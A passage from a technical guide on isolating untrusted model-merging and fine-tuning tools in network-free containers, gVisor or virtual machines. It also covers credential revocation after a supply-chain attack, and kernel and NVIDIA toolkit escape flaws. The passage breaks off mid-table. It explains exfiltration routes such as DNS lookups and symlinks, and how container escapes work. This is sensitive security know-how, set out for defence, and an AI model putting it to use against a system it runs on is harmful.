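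3. **Revoke all of them before creating any replacement.** Accounts that can reset or create other credentials come first, such as email, the password manager and cloud administration. Changing a password may leave old sessions and tokens valid, so the user has to end those separately.
4. **Check the accounts for changes that outlast revocation**, such as an unfamiliar SSH key, a new collaborator or a repository like tpcp-docs. On Hugging Face, the commit history shows whether anyone has replaced a model's files.
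5. **Rebuild from a clean base.** That means a new installation of the operating system if the code ran on the host, or a new virtual machine and image if it did not get out of them.
6. **Create new credentials on the rebuilt machine**, with narrower scopes than before.

On Hugging Face, some actions that look like revocation leave the token working. `hf auth logout` deletes only the tokens stored on the machine, so a stolen copy still works. When an organisation's administrator revokes a member's token, the token loses access to that organisation but still works everywhere else. To disable a token completely, its owner can delete or refresh it in the account settings. Anyone who has the token's value can also revoke it without logging in, by sending it to a public revocation address, and Hugging Face then emails the owner. That address returns the same response whether or not the token existed,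 so the researcher should check in the settings that the token is gone.

A rebuild also removes background services like the one in the March LiteLLM malware. The malicious Trivy program installed a similar service on developers' own machines, which waited five minutes and then repeatedly checked an outside address for more code to run. New keys on such a machine would have been open to theft as soon as the user saved them. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, also thought a rebuild might often be the safest course after the LiteLLM attack.

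## Running the tool in a network-free container

After the connected phase the researcher has a finished image, two model folders and a configuration file. The shortest command that merges the models is this:

```
docker run -v "$PWD:/work" -w /work IMAGE_ID \
  mergekit-yaml merge.yml ./merged
```

Even this command hides most of the home directory from the tool. But the tool still runs as root inside the container, has a working network connection and can overwrite the original models. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no resource limits by default, so the tool can also use as much memory and processor time as the host allows. Each option below fixes one of these problems.

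### Cutting the network

The option `--network none` starts the container in a network namespace that contains only a loopback interface. Each network namespace has its own set of the kernel's networking resources, including network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers (Linux man-pages, *network_namespaces(7)*). A physical network card can be in only one namespace at a time, and it normally stays in the host's.

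To connect a container, Docker usually creates two virtual network devices that work like the ends of a cable, one in the container's network namespace and one on the host. With the `none` network setting, Docker doesn't create them, so when code in the container tries to reach an outside address, the kernel finds no route and returns an error, whichever library the code uses.

Programs in the container can still reach each other at the loopback address 127.0.0.1, which some training tools use to coordinate their processes. That address is private to the container, so the code can't use it to reach a notebook server or a database on the workstation. According to Docker's *None network driver*, this loopback has no IPv6 address, so a program that requires IPv6 will fail.

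### What the namespace leaves open

A container without a network can still use a Unix socket, such as the one an SSH agent uses, if the socket's file is mounted in the container. A network namespace isolates only abstract Unix sockets, which exist as names in the kernel rather than as files.

The Docker socket is the most dangerous example, because it gives control of the Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers and normally runs as root. Code in a network-free container could use the socket to start a second container that has network access and, as Docker warns, unrestricted access to the host's files. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because sending a message through a socket doesn't count as changing the socket file.

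The Docker socket is usually at `/run/docker.sock`. iximiuz Labs points out a second socket at `/run/containerd/containerd.sock`, which belongs to a program that Docker uses to run containers. Sharing `/run` or `/var/run` with the container exposes both sockets. The `--use-api-socket` option exposes the Docker socket and the user's registry logins.

Data can also leave a network-free container through shared folders. If a cloud service synchronises the output folder, it will upload whatever a hostile tool writes there. A tool could also write a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) that is named `config.json` but points to the user's SSH key. The key is not inside the container, but a program on the host that follows the link would read it and might publish it. The user can list such links by running `find merged -type l` on the host before any other program opens the folder.

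### User, privileges and capabilities

By default, root in a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host. The option `--user 10001:10001` runs the tool under an ID that should not belong to any account on the workstation. Many recipes use the researcher's own ID instead, which avoids file ownership problems. But a process that escaped from the container would then have the researcher's permissions, whereas one running as user 10001 would have almost none.

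A process without root rights can sometimes get them back, usually through a setuid program such as `sudo`, which runs with the rights of its owner instead of the person who started it. Project Atomic (2016) showed that a non-root process in a container could regain fourteen capabilities if the image included such a program, including ignoring file permissions and changing to another user. A merge needs none of these capabilities because it only reads, calculates and writes. `--cap-drop ALL` removes all fourteen, and `--security-opt no-new-privileges=true` stops setuid programs from raising anyone's rights.

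Some instructions for GPU tools recommend running the container with `--privileged`, which removes most of its isolation. The option enables every capability, gives access to all the host's devices and switches off Docker's default filter on system calls. Docker warns that such a container can take control of the host. If a tool's instructions include the option, a researcher should try the tool without it and see what fails.

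### Files the tool can write

`--read-only` makes the image's own file system unwritable, so the tool can't replace installed programs or add a startup file. Three mounts then supply the files for the merge:

```
--mount type=bind,src="$PWD/inputs",dst=/inputs,readonly
--mount type=bind,src="$PWD/merge.yml",dst=/merge.yml,readonly
--mount type=bind,src="$PWD/merged",dst=/merged
```

The kernel blocks every write to the first two, even from a process that owns the files, so the tool can write output only to the third. Docker recommends `--mount` over the older `-v`. If the researcher misspells the path with `-v`, Docker creates an empty folder with that name and the tool reports that the model is missing, whereas `--mount` stops with an error.

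Most programs also need somewhere to put temporary files. `--tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=2g` lets them store up to 2 GB in memory, and the files are lost when the container stops. `noexec` prevents the tool from directly running programs it unpacks there, but Python can still read and execute a script from that folder.

### Memory, processes and disk

If a tool uses up the host's memory, the Linux kernel starts killing processes to free some, and it may kill processes unrelated to the tool. Setting `--memory 16g --memory-swap 16g` confines the problem to the container. With only `--memory 16g`, the container could use another 16 GB of swap, which is disk space used as memory and is far slower.

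The right limit depends on the job. The sandbox company Union.ai suggests in its guide *GPU* a minimum of 16 GB and four processor cores for PyTorch on one Nvidia L4, and warns that `import torch` can fail if the limit is too low. `docker stats` shows how much a running container uses.

`--pids-limit 512` limits the container to 512 processes and threads in total, so code that keeps starting copies of itself can't prevent the workstation from starting anything else. The hosting company CubePath considers 100 to 500 enough for most web applications, but a training run may need more because numerical libraries often start a thread per processor core in every process. `--ulimit nproc` is a poor substitute because it counts a user's processes across all containers.

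Docker's option for disk space, `--storage-opt size=`, applies to the container's own file system, which is already read-only here. A faulty tool would fill the output folder instead. The researcher can limit that folder by making it a disk of fixed size, stored in one file:

```
fallocate -l 20G merged.img && mkfs.ext4 -q merged.img
mkdir merged && sudo mount -o loop,nosuid,nodev merged.img merged
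sudo rmdir merged/lost+found && sudo chown 10001:10001 merged
```

The file takes up about 21.5 GB, enough for the 16.4 GB result, and brings the job's total to about 54 GB.

### GPU access

The example merge can run on the CPU, so its command doesn't give the container access to the GPU or the graphics driver. For jobs that need a GPU, `--gpus device=0` adds the first Nvidia GPU if the host has Nvidia's container software.

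Fine-tuning tools often load data in several processes that exchange it through shared memory, and Docker's default of 64 MB is too small for many of them. Setting `--shm-size 2g` solves this. Recipes often use `--ipc=host` instead, but that gives the container access to the host's shared memory, which the tool doesn't need.

### The complete command

A Bash array stores the options, so that the tests and the real run use exactly the same ones:

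```bash
opts=(
  --pull never
  --network none
  --user 10001:10001
  --security-opt no-new-privileges=true
  --cap-drop ALL
  --read-only
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/inputs",dst=/inputs,readonly
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/merge.yml",dst=/merge.yml,readonly
  --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/merged",dst=/merged
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=2g
  --memory 16g --memory-swap 16g
  --pids-limit 512
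  --env HOME=/tmp --env USER=merge --env HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1
  --workdir /
)
docker create --name merge-8b "${opts[@]}" IMAGE_ID \
  mergekit-yaml merge.yml ./merged
docker start -a merge-8b
```

`--pull never` prevents Docker from downloading an image if the researcher mistypes its identifier. `HOME` sends cache files to the temporary folder. `USER` gives user 10001 a name, because some PyTorch functions fail if they can't find one.

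These restrictions cause recognisable errors, though the wording varies between programs:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Temporary failure in name resolution", "Network is unreachable" or long retries | `--network none` | Find the file the tool wants and fetch it in the connected phase |
| "Permission denied" in /merged | `--user` | Give the folder to user 10001 |
| "Permission denied" in /inputs | `--user` | Run `chmod -R a+rX inputs` on the host |
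| "uid not found: 10001" | `--user` without a name | Set `USER` |
| `sudo` refuses to run | `no-new-privileges` | Install the missing software when building the image |
| "Operation not permitted" when changing a file's owner | `--cap-drop ALL` | Prepare the files on the host |
| "Read-only file system" | `--read-only` or a read-only mount | Direct the tool's cache to /tmp |
| "failed to map segment from shared object" | `noexec` on /tmp | Replace `noexec` with `exec` for tools that compile GPU code |
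| "Killed", or exit code 137 | `--memory` | Raise the limit or use smaller batches |
| "can't start new thread" or "Resource temporarily unavailable" | `--pids-limit` | Raise the limit or use fewer workers |
| "No space left on device" | Size of /tmp or the output disk | Check both with `df -h` |
| "Bus error" while loading training data | Too little shared memory | Add `--shm-size` |
| "could not select device driver" | No Nvidia container software | Install it on the host |

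*How to Diagnose and Fix Docker OOMKilled Errors* explains that exit code 137 is 128 plus 9, the number of Linux's kill signal. A person can send the same signal, so the researcher should confirm the cause with `docker inspect --format '{{.State.OOMKilled}}' merge-8b`. This works only while the container exists, so the command omits `--rm`, which deletes a container as soon as it exits. The researcher deletes the container afterwards with `docker rm merge-8b`.

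### Acceptance tests

A misspelled option or a forgotten mount can leave a gap without causing an error. Before starting the merge, the researcher can open a shell with the same options:

```
docker run --rm -it "${opts[@]}" IMAGE_ID sh
```

and check each restriction from inside:

| Command | Expected result |
|---|---|
| `id -u` | 10001 |
| `grep Cap /proc/self/status` | Only zeros after each name |
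| `grep NoNewPrivs /proc/self/status` | 1 |
| `ls /sys/class/net` | `lo`, plus inactive tunnel devices on some hosts |
| `python -c 'import socket; socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 5)'` | "Network is unreachable" |
| `touch /test` | "Read-only file system" |
| `touch /inputs/test` | "Read-only file system" |
| `touch /merged/test && rm /merged/test` | No error |
| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/memory.max` | 17179869184 |
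| `cat /sys/fs/cgroup/pids.max` | 512 |
| `df -h /merged` | About 20 GB |

User 10001 can't write to `/test` even on a writable file system, so a "Permission denied" error would mean that `--read-only` is missing. The network test needs a control, because the connection would fail on an offline workstation even without isolation. The same Python command should succeed in a container started from the plain base image with networking enabled.

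A hostile package could have replaced `grep` or `touch` in the image, so the host's record of the container's settings is better evidence than checks run inside the container. `docker create` prepares the container without starting it, and `docker inspect merge-8b` then lists the settings Docker will apply. The list should show the network mode `none`, a read-only root file system, `Privileged` set to false and three mounts.

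GPU jobs need one more test, a real calculation:

```
python -c 'import torch; a = torch.randn(2048, 2048, device="cuda"); print((a @ a).sum().item())'
```

Checking that `nvidia-smi` lists the card is not enough. In one of Union.ai's sandbox modes, `nvidia-smi` worked, but CUDA, the Nvidia software PyTorch uses for its calculations, would not start.

The last test is the rehearsal merge of the two 0.6B models, now with all the restrictions in place.

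### Rootless Docker and Podman

Docker normally keeps a daemon running as root on the host. Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how to run both the daemon and the containers without root. Podman, a container program that accepts nearly the same commands as Docker, has no permanent daemon and can also run as an ordinary user.

Both rootless versions use a user namespace, which translates user IDs between the container and the host. Root in the container maps to the researcher's account on the host, and user 10001 maps to an ID from the range reserved for the researcher in `/etc/subuid`. Someone who escapes from the container therefore doesn't have root on the host. Because of this translation, the earlier `chown` command sets the wrong owner. With Podman, the researcher takes ownership of the output folder and then runs `podman unshare chown 10001:10001 merged`, which applies the translated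 ID.

In rootless mode, Docker's memory and process limits work only on a host with systemd and version 2 of cgroups, the kernel's system for rationing resources, according to Rootless Containers, a site about running containers without root. The two `/sys/fs/cgroup` tests show whether these limits are in force. Without systemd and cgroups version 2, a researcher can use older per-process limits, but Docker warns that the process in the container can switch these off. Rootless Docker also does not support AppArmor, an extra layer of Linux access rules, according to Docker.

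Podman grants fewer capabilities than Docker by default (Cao 2024, *Linux Capabilities in Docker and Podman*), but `--cap-drop ALL` removes that difference.

GPU access is most likely to break. In *"NvRmMemInitNvmap failed with Permission denied" error when running nvidia-docker in rootless mode*, a user of a Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots and similar devices, reports that the same image found the GPU under ordinary Docker but not under rootless Docker. If the user has access to the GPU only through a group, Podman needs `--group-add keep-groups` to pass that membership into the container.

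Rootless Podman is the better choice for the merge on the CPU because it runs without a root daemon and needs only some extra setup. It is also worth trying first for a GPU job. If the calculation test fails and an hour of adjustment doesn't help, ordinary Docker with the same restrictions is a reasonable fallback.

RamaLama, which runs local models but does not edit them, shows that such settings are practical for ordinary users. According to Red Hat, RamaLama uses rootless containers by default, on either Podman or Docker, and applies most of the restrictions in the command above. An editing run should also have limits on disk space, memory and processes, which are not in Red Hat's list of defaults.

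### Offline mode is not a block

`HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` is no substitute for `--network none`, because hostile code can ignore it and honest code sometimes handles it badly.

In *Load a cached custom model in offline mode*, a user set the corresponding variable for Transformers, but loading still hung on a network request. The script set the variable after importing the library and also enabled forced download, and either might explain the failure. Setting the variable with `--env`, as the merge command does, puts it in place before Python starts.

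Some libraries have also had trouble loading local files offline. Wauplin, a Hugging Face developer, changed Diffusers to fall back on local files when offline mode blocked a request (*Respect offline mode when loading pipeline*). debanjum proposed a fix for another library call that waited for a timeout before looking on the disk (*Default to downloading model from local files only when in offline mode*).

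### What fine-tuning tools send

Some tools send data to their developers during normal use. TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models, sends one message each time a program creates a trainer. According to Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection*, the message contains the library's version, the type of trainer, the model's architecture, the GPU model and a few similar details. It leaves out model names, file paths and training data, though the server can see the sender's IP address. TRL sends nothing in offline mode.

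Axolotl sends usage reports through PostHog, an analytics service, by default. Axolotl's *Telemetry* lists their contents as training progress, memory use, error messages with personal information removed, and the names of models from an approved list of publishers. The documented way to turn the reports off is to set `AXOLOTL_DO_NOT_TRACK=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1`, so users should not rely on Hugging Face's offline setting to stop them.

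Axolotl also waits ten seconds before training starts so that people see the notice, unless the user has explicitly turned the reports on or off. A script that launches 100 short runs would spend about 17 minutes waiting. Adding `--env AXOLOTL_DO_NOT_TRACK=1` removes the delay.

Both projects openly document the reports their tools send, and neither tool's reports are a sign of malice. A connection attempt in a log therefore proves little about whether a tool is malicious.

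A network failure can waste more work if it happens when a tool is saving its results. In *How to disable Huggingface Hub during Trainer saving of PEFT models?*, a user traced a crashed training run to PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods. While saving a checkpoint to the local disk, PEFT checked whether a file existed on Hugging Face, which was unavailable at that moment. The request timed out and the save failed. A rehearsal for fine-tuning should therefore continue until the tool has saved a checkpoint and loaded it again.

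### Letting a few addresses through

Some jobs need network access. For example, a search tool may use a commercial model for grading and not let the researcher move that step outside the container. A compromise for such cases is an allowlisting proxy, a program that forwards connections to approved host names and refuses the rest.

Setting `HTTPS_PROXY` inside the container is not enough, since hostile code can ignore that variable as easily as it ignores offline mode. The container must have no other way out:

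```
docker network create --internal sealed
docker network create outside
docker run -d --name gate --network sealed \
  --network outside PROXY_IMAGE
```

The tool's container then uses `--network sealed` in place of `--network none`, plus `--env HTTPS_PROXY=http://gate:3128`. Docker provides no route from an internal network to the internet, so a program can't reach the internet by bypassing the proxy. The program may still reach services on the workstation that accept connections from any address, which `--network none` would prevent.

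The proxy can normally read only the host name of an encrypted connection, so it can't distinguish the researcher's account at an approved service from anyone else's. If huggingface.co is on the approved list, hostile code can use the attacker's token to upload private weights to the attacker's repository. Removing the researcher's credentials from the container doesn't prevent this. Broad entries are worse, because approving every address under a cloud provider's storage domain approves every customer's storage, including the attacker's.

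The domain name system (DNS), which turns host names into numerical addresses, can also carry data. An attacker who owns a domain controls the server that handles lookups for it. Malware can put stolen text into a name, as in `SECRET.attacker.example`, and look up its address. The local DNS server forwards the lookup to the attacker's server, so the text gets out even though the malware never connects to that server directly. A name can have at most 253 characters, which is enough for an access token. Sending Qwen3-8B's 16.4 GB of weights this way would take over 100 million lookups.

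The proxy should do all DNS lookups, and only for approved names. Until Docker fixed CVE-2024-29018 in 2024, containers on an internal network could still resolve outside names on some hosts. To test for this, the researcher runs `getent hosts example.com` in the tool's container, which should return nothing.

An organisation can avoid contacting outside addresses by keeping a mirror, its own copy of the models it uses, but tools don't always work with one. A user of the fine-tuning tool Unsloth reported in *pulling models from local repository breaks with new name in lower case* (2025) that loading through a company mirror had stopped working. Passing the tool a local folder avoids any lookup by name.

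A proxy is good enough when the container holds nothing private, since an attacker who gets past it gains little. If the container holds private weights or training data, an attacker could send them out through the proxy, so it is worth changing the tool to pass answers and scores through the output folder instead.

### macOS and Windows

On macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine. The example merge works there because it runs on the CPU, but the virtual machine must have at least 16 GB of free memory. The commands that create the output disk are for Linux. On a Mac, a fixed-size disk image made with Disk Utility can replace that disk.

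Windows users with an Nvidia card can usually run GPU jobs too. They install WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, and enter the same commands in its terminal, including `--gpus`. Containers that run Windows itself are less suitable, because only one of Docker's two isolation modes for them accepts devices such as GPUs, and that mode shares the host's kernel.

On a Mac, a Linux container can't use Metal, Apple's interface for GPU calculations. MLX and PyTorch both rely on Metal to use the GPU, so a tool that needs it has to run directly on macOS, where none of the options above apply. A separate user account without administrator rights keeps the tool away from most of the researcher's files but leaves the network on. The macOS command `sandbox-exec` can deny a program network access:

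```
sandbox-exec -p '(version 1)(allow default)(deny network*)' COMMAND
```

Apple has deprecated this command, so a future version of macOS may drop it. It is also weaker than an empty network namespace, because the program might get an unrestricted browser to open an address that contains stolen data.

A Mac owner who has to fine-tune with an untrusted tool is usually better off using a borrowed or rented Linux machine. For example, a Docker tutorial uses Unsloth to fine-tune a model of less than 1 GB through Docker Offload, which runs containers on cloud machines. Renting moves the risk away from the workstation, but it suits public data better than private data because the model and training data sit on another company's computer.

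## How much risk each kind of isolation removes

Every limit in the merge command depends on the host's kernel, which the container shares. Programs open files, start processes and reserve memory by sending the kernel requests called system calls. If code in the container can exploit a flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls, it may take control of the kernel, and then none of the limits hold.

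### Flaws in a shared kernel

Researchers disclosed such a flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), at the end of April 2026. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), it dates from kernel version 4.14, released in 2017, and lets an ordinary user change four bytes in the kernel's in-memory copy of any file they can read. An attacker can use this to gain root access. A read-only mount does not prevent the change, so a hostile tool might also have altered the input weights that other programs read. The alteration would have lasted until the kernel discarded its copy.

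Docker notes that an exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a patched kernel. Version 29.4.3 of Docker Engine protects its containers even on an unpatched kernel, but upgrading Docker doesn't protect Podman users. dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) describes a test in which an administrator of build servers for GNOME, a Linux desktop project, ran the exploit in a rootless Podman container, and the kernel blocked it from gaining root. The test covered one exploit on one configuration, so a different exploit of the same flaw might still have worked.

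CVE-2026-80521, a flaw in the kernel's code for Unix sockets, is harder to defend against with container settings. *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that an unprivileged process in a standard container can use it to become root on the host. `--network none` and `--cap-drop ALL` probably would not have helped, because a program can create Unix sockets without a network or any capability. Kernel developers fixed the flaw on 6 August 2026. The security company Depthfirst published a working exploit 47 days later, and Ubuntu's two latest long-term releases were still vulnerable the next day. Whittaker knew of no confirmed attacks.

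Other flaws cannot be exploited from inside a well-configured container. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes CVE-2026-72018, which gives root rights to a user who already has the network administration capability. The merge command drops that capability, so the tool could not have used the flaw. A container started with `--privileged` would have been exposed.

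Depthfirst concludes from this year's flaws that containers are no longer a security boundary. It counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by about the end of September, Cybernews reports. That count overstates the danger, because kernel developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of those bugs offer no way out of a container. Depthfirst also sells security software, but its complaint about slow patches is sound, as the 47 days above show. It expects AI models to make it easy for attackers with few resources to turn a published fix into an exploit.

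Attackers use container escapes in supply-chain attacks. According to iThome's *容器逃逸*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw published four years earlier, and Kaspersky had already reported its use in a supply-chain campaign. A host with current updates would not have had this flaw. Installing kernel updates before a long run is probably the easiest protection against escapes, though the host normally has to restart before a new kernel takes effect.

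### What GPU access adds

A program in a GPU container also sends commands to Nvidia's driver, which runs partly inside the host's kernel. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws that Nvidia fixed in one update to its drivers and related software. The most severe, CVE-2026-24187, could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Two others, in the part of the Linux driver that manages memory shared between the processor and the GPU, could let an unprivileged program disrupt the system. TechRadar gives 590.48.01 as the fixed version for Linux.

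Docker's `--gpus` option relies on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a separate program that makes the driver's files and devices available while a container starts. Some of its steps run as root on the host. A flaw in those steps can let an attacker escape the container before any of its limits take effect.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that gave a hostile container full root access to the host. It affects versions up to 1.17.7, although versions before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one operating mode, and is fixed in 1.17.8. The toolkit's set-up step accepted settings from the image without restricting them, so the attacker had to supply the image or control its settings. A package that pip installs can add files to an image but cannot change these settings, which come from the base image and the build file. A hostile dependency alone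 therefore should not have been able to exploit the flaw in an image that the researcher built. A researcher who ran a tool's ready-made image would not have had this protection. Wiz recommends first patching hosts that run images from public or untrusted sources.

For people who cannot upgrade yet, Nvidia offers a setting that turns off the vulnerable step. In `/etc/nvidia-container-toolkit/config.toml`, it is:

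```toml
[features]
disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook = true
```

CVE-2026-24260 affects versions up to 1.19.0, and version 1.19.1 fixes it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes it as a time-of-check to time-of-use race condition, which means an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit acts on it. A successful attacker can run code, gain higher privileges and alter data. Red Hat knows of no workaround that meets its standards, so users have to upgrade.

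The public records leave it unclear whether an attacker needs a hostile image to exploit this second flaw. Nvidia rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10 and assumes an attacker with low-level rights and no help from the user, according to the entry reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) instead assumes an attacker with no rights and a user who takes some action, which would fit a user starting a hostile image. Until someone publishes the details, it is safer to assume that a hostile package in the researcher's own image could exploit the flaw.

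An earlier toolkit flaw, CVE-2025-23359, supports that caution. It is another race condition, described in a February 2025 advisory from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports software flaws. An attacker only needs to run code within a container to exploit it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned of a similar flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in versions up to 1.16.1, and iThome notes that Nvidia's first fix for it was incomplete. Because three of these four toolkit flaws are race conditions, a fifth would not be surprising.

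| Flaw | Affected | Fix | Open to code in an image the user built? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | No, if the base image and build file are clean |
| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | versions before the early 2025 fix | a later release | Yes |
| Toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 | up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | Unclear, so assume yes |
| Kernel, Copy Fail | kernels since 2017 | patched kernel or Docker Engine 29.4.3 | Yes |
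| Kernel, CVE-2026-80521 | Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, among others | patched kernel | Yes |

The command `nvidia-ctk --version` shows the installed toolkit version. The toolkit and driver flaws do not affect the example merge, because its container gets no GPU.

### After Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

At the Pwn2Own contest, researchers demonstrate unpublished flaws for prize money, and the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, passes the details to the vendors. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that on 14 May a researcher from IBM's X-Force team exploited the toolkit with a single bug and won $50,000. A second team failed to get its toolkit exploit working in the time allowed. Childs gives no technical details of the bug.

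According to securitypointbreak (2026), the contest rules give vendors 90 days to release a patch before the organiser publishes the details. That period ended on 12 August. CVE-2026-24260 might be the contest bug. The release notice *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.19.1* appeared by 22 May, eight days after the demonstration, and Nvidia published the flaw on 1 July. But neither Nvidia's entry nor Red Hat's mentions the contest, and eight days is a short time to fix, test and release. Version 1.19.1 therefore fixes every toolkit flaw in the table but might not fix the contest bug.

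### gVisor

gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is a program without the powers of a real kernel. When the tool makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries it out itself, as gVisor's *GPU Support* explains. gVisor sometimes needs the host's kernel for this, but a filter limits it to a fixed set of calls. An attacker would first have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the few parts of the host's kernel that the filter leaves reachable.

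The documentation lists two older escapes, CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2024-21626, that gVisor blocks because the program never reaches the vulnerable code. By the same reasoning, gVisor should block the Unix socket flaw from August, since it provides the container's Unix sockets itself.

GPU commands are the main exception. gVisor can't carry them out, so it relays them to Nvidia's driver on the host. It forwards only commands on an approved list, but it does not check the memory that the GPU reads and writes. The tool can exploit a flaw in an approved command much as it could from an ordinary container. gVisor also exposes the device file for the driver's shared-memory component, so the tool might have been able to reach the two flaws in that component. The toolkit may still help set up the container, and both it and the driver need updates with or without gVisor.

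Once gVisor is installed, the option `--runtime=runsc` selects it for a Docker container, and the researcher should then repeat the acceptance tests. A GPU job also needs gVisor's `--nvproxy` setting. The hardware limits are fairly strict:

- gVisor relays calls only to Nvidia driver versions that it knows, and the match has to be exact. `runsc nvproxy list-supported-drivers` prints the list.
- The official list of GPUs consists mostly of data-centre cards. The gVisor developers expect consumer cards of the same generations to work too, including the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090.
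- Older cards that need Nvidia's proprietary driver, such as the V100, do not work, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*.
- Some software uses GPU commands that gVisor does not relay, and it fails with an error.

A user can force gVisor to accept an Nvidia driver that is not on its supported list, but the developers do not support this. Installing an older driver that is on the list would bring back flaws that Nvidia has since fixed.

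### Virtual machines

A tool in a virtual machine runs on its own kernel. An exploit like the one for Copy Fail gives the attacker control of the virtual machine, but to reach the host, the attacker needs a second flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that serves the virtual machine. Ed Woodruff, an engineer quoted by Cybernews, argues that hypervisors expose far less code to attack than the kernel does, and that the kernel has orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities. He also notes that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim has found four flaws in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

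Two escapes in late 2026 show how much the configuration matters. PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a flaw in how the host's kernel processes network packets from a virtual machine. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw's discoverer read host memory from inside live sandboxes at Vercel, a hosting company, but ran code on a host only in lab tests. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* puts the leak at about 32 bytes per packet and traces the bug to 2008. Kernel versions 6.12.113, 6.18.57 and 7.2.11, among others, include the fix.

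Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* explains that the attack starts when code in the virtual machine sends certain packets. A virtual machine without a network card cannot send them. Removing the network is usually a defence against theft, but it would probably have prevented this escape too.

The other escape, CVE-2026-99312, let researchers read about 127 GB of memory on a DigitalOcean host. According to TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, it requires an AMD processor, root rights in the virtual machine, and nested virtualisation, which lets one virtual machine run another. TecAdmin sees little risk for people who run virtual machines only for themselves, because an attacker would already need root in one. That reasoning is weaker when the virtual machine is there to run untrusted code, since the tool itself may be the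 attacker. A merge doesn't need nested virtualisation, so the researcher can turn it off if `cat /sys/module/kvm_amd/parameters/nested` prints `1` or `Y`.

Shared folders are another weak point. Docker Sandboxes, a product that isolates AI agents, had two flaws that let a hostile guest cross the boundary of the shared workspace and reach files or sockets on the host. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that version 0.42.0 fixes both, and that Docker advised users who could not update to avoid writable host folders. Virtual disks avoid shared folders altogether. On Linux, the following command starts a virtual machine with the tool on one disk, the inputs on a read-only second disk and room for the output on a third:

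```
virt-install --name merge --memory 16384 --vcpus 8 \
  --import --disk path=tool.qcow2 \
  --disk path=inputs.img,format=raw,readonly=on \
  --disk path=output.img,format=raw \
  --network none --graphics none --osinfo linux2022
```

The researcher prepares `tool.qcow2` in the connected phase, as with the container image.

With GPU passthrough, the host gives the whole card to the virtual machine and the driver runs on the virtual machine's kernel, so a flaw in the driver compromises the virtual machine and not the host. The processor and motherboard must have an IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can access, and the researcher has to enable it in the firmware settings. The host can't use the card while the virtual machine has it, so a workstation usually needs a second GPU or a processor with built-in graphics for its screen. On some motherboards the card shares an IOMMU group with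 other devices, which then have to go to the virtual machine too. Setting this up for the first time on a machine can take a day.

Passthrough still exposes the hypervisor and the card's firmware. Hostile code that changed the firmware could outlast the virtual machine, although modern cards accept only signed firmware. Lightweight virtual machines, or microVMs, are easier to start but often can't use a GPU. Google's cloud container service, for example, offers microVMs that start in one or two seconds but don't support GPUs, so it directs GPU jobs to gVisor.

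### A separate or rented machine

A second computer with no personal data or logins protects the workstation better than any software barrier, because the tool never runs on the workstation's kernel. An old desktop without a GPU is enough for the example merge. The researcher can copy the inputs over on an external disk and leave the network cable unplugged and the wireless off. If the machine stays on the home network, hostile code can attack the router, a file server or the workstation itself.

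Renting a machine solves the hardware problem, but the provider controls the machine and could read private weights on it. Other customers may also share the hardware, and the DigitalOcean test shows that a flaw in the hypervisor can expose everybody's memory. Some companies rent out containers that share one GPU server. Wiz warns that a customer with a hostile image could have used CVE-2025-23266 to take over such a server and copy the other customers' models. A researcher whose own image was safe would still have been exposed. Renting a whole machine costs more than renting a container on a shared one, but it is worth the extra money for private weights.

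A rented machine normally needs a network connection so its user can log in, but the tool can still run there in a container without network access.

### Five setups compared

"Escape" in the table covers virtual machines as well as containers. The last setup assumes virtual disks instead of shared folders.

| Setup | Theft of the workstation's credentials | Theft of private weights and data in the run | Damage to the workstation |
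|---|---|---|---|
| No isolation | Possible at once | Possible at once | Anything the user can change |
| Container with network and secrets | Possible for every secret passed in; an escape for the rest | Possible at once | Writable mounts; an escape for the rest |
| Container with network, no secrets | Needs an escape | Possible at once | Writable mounts; an escape for the rest |
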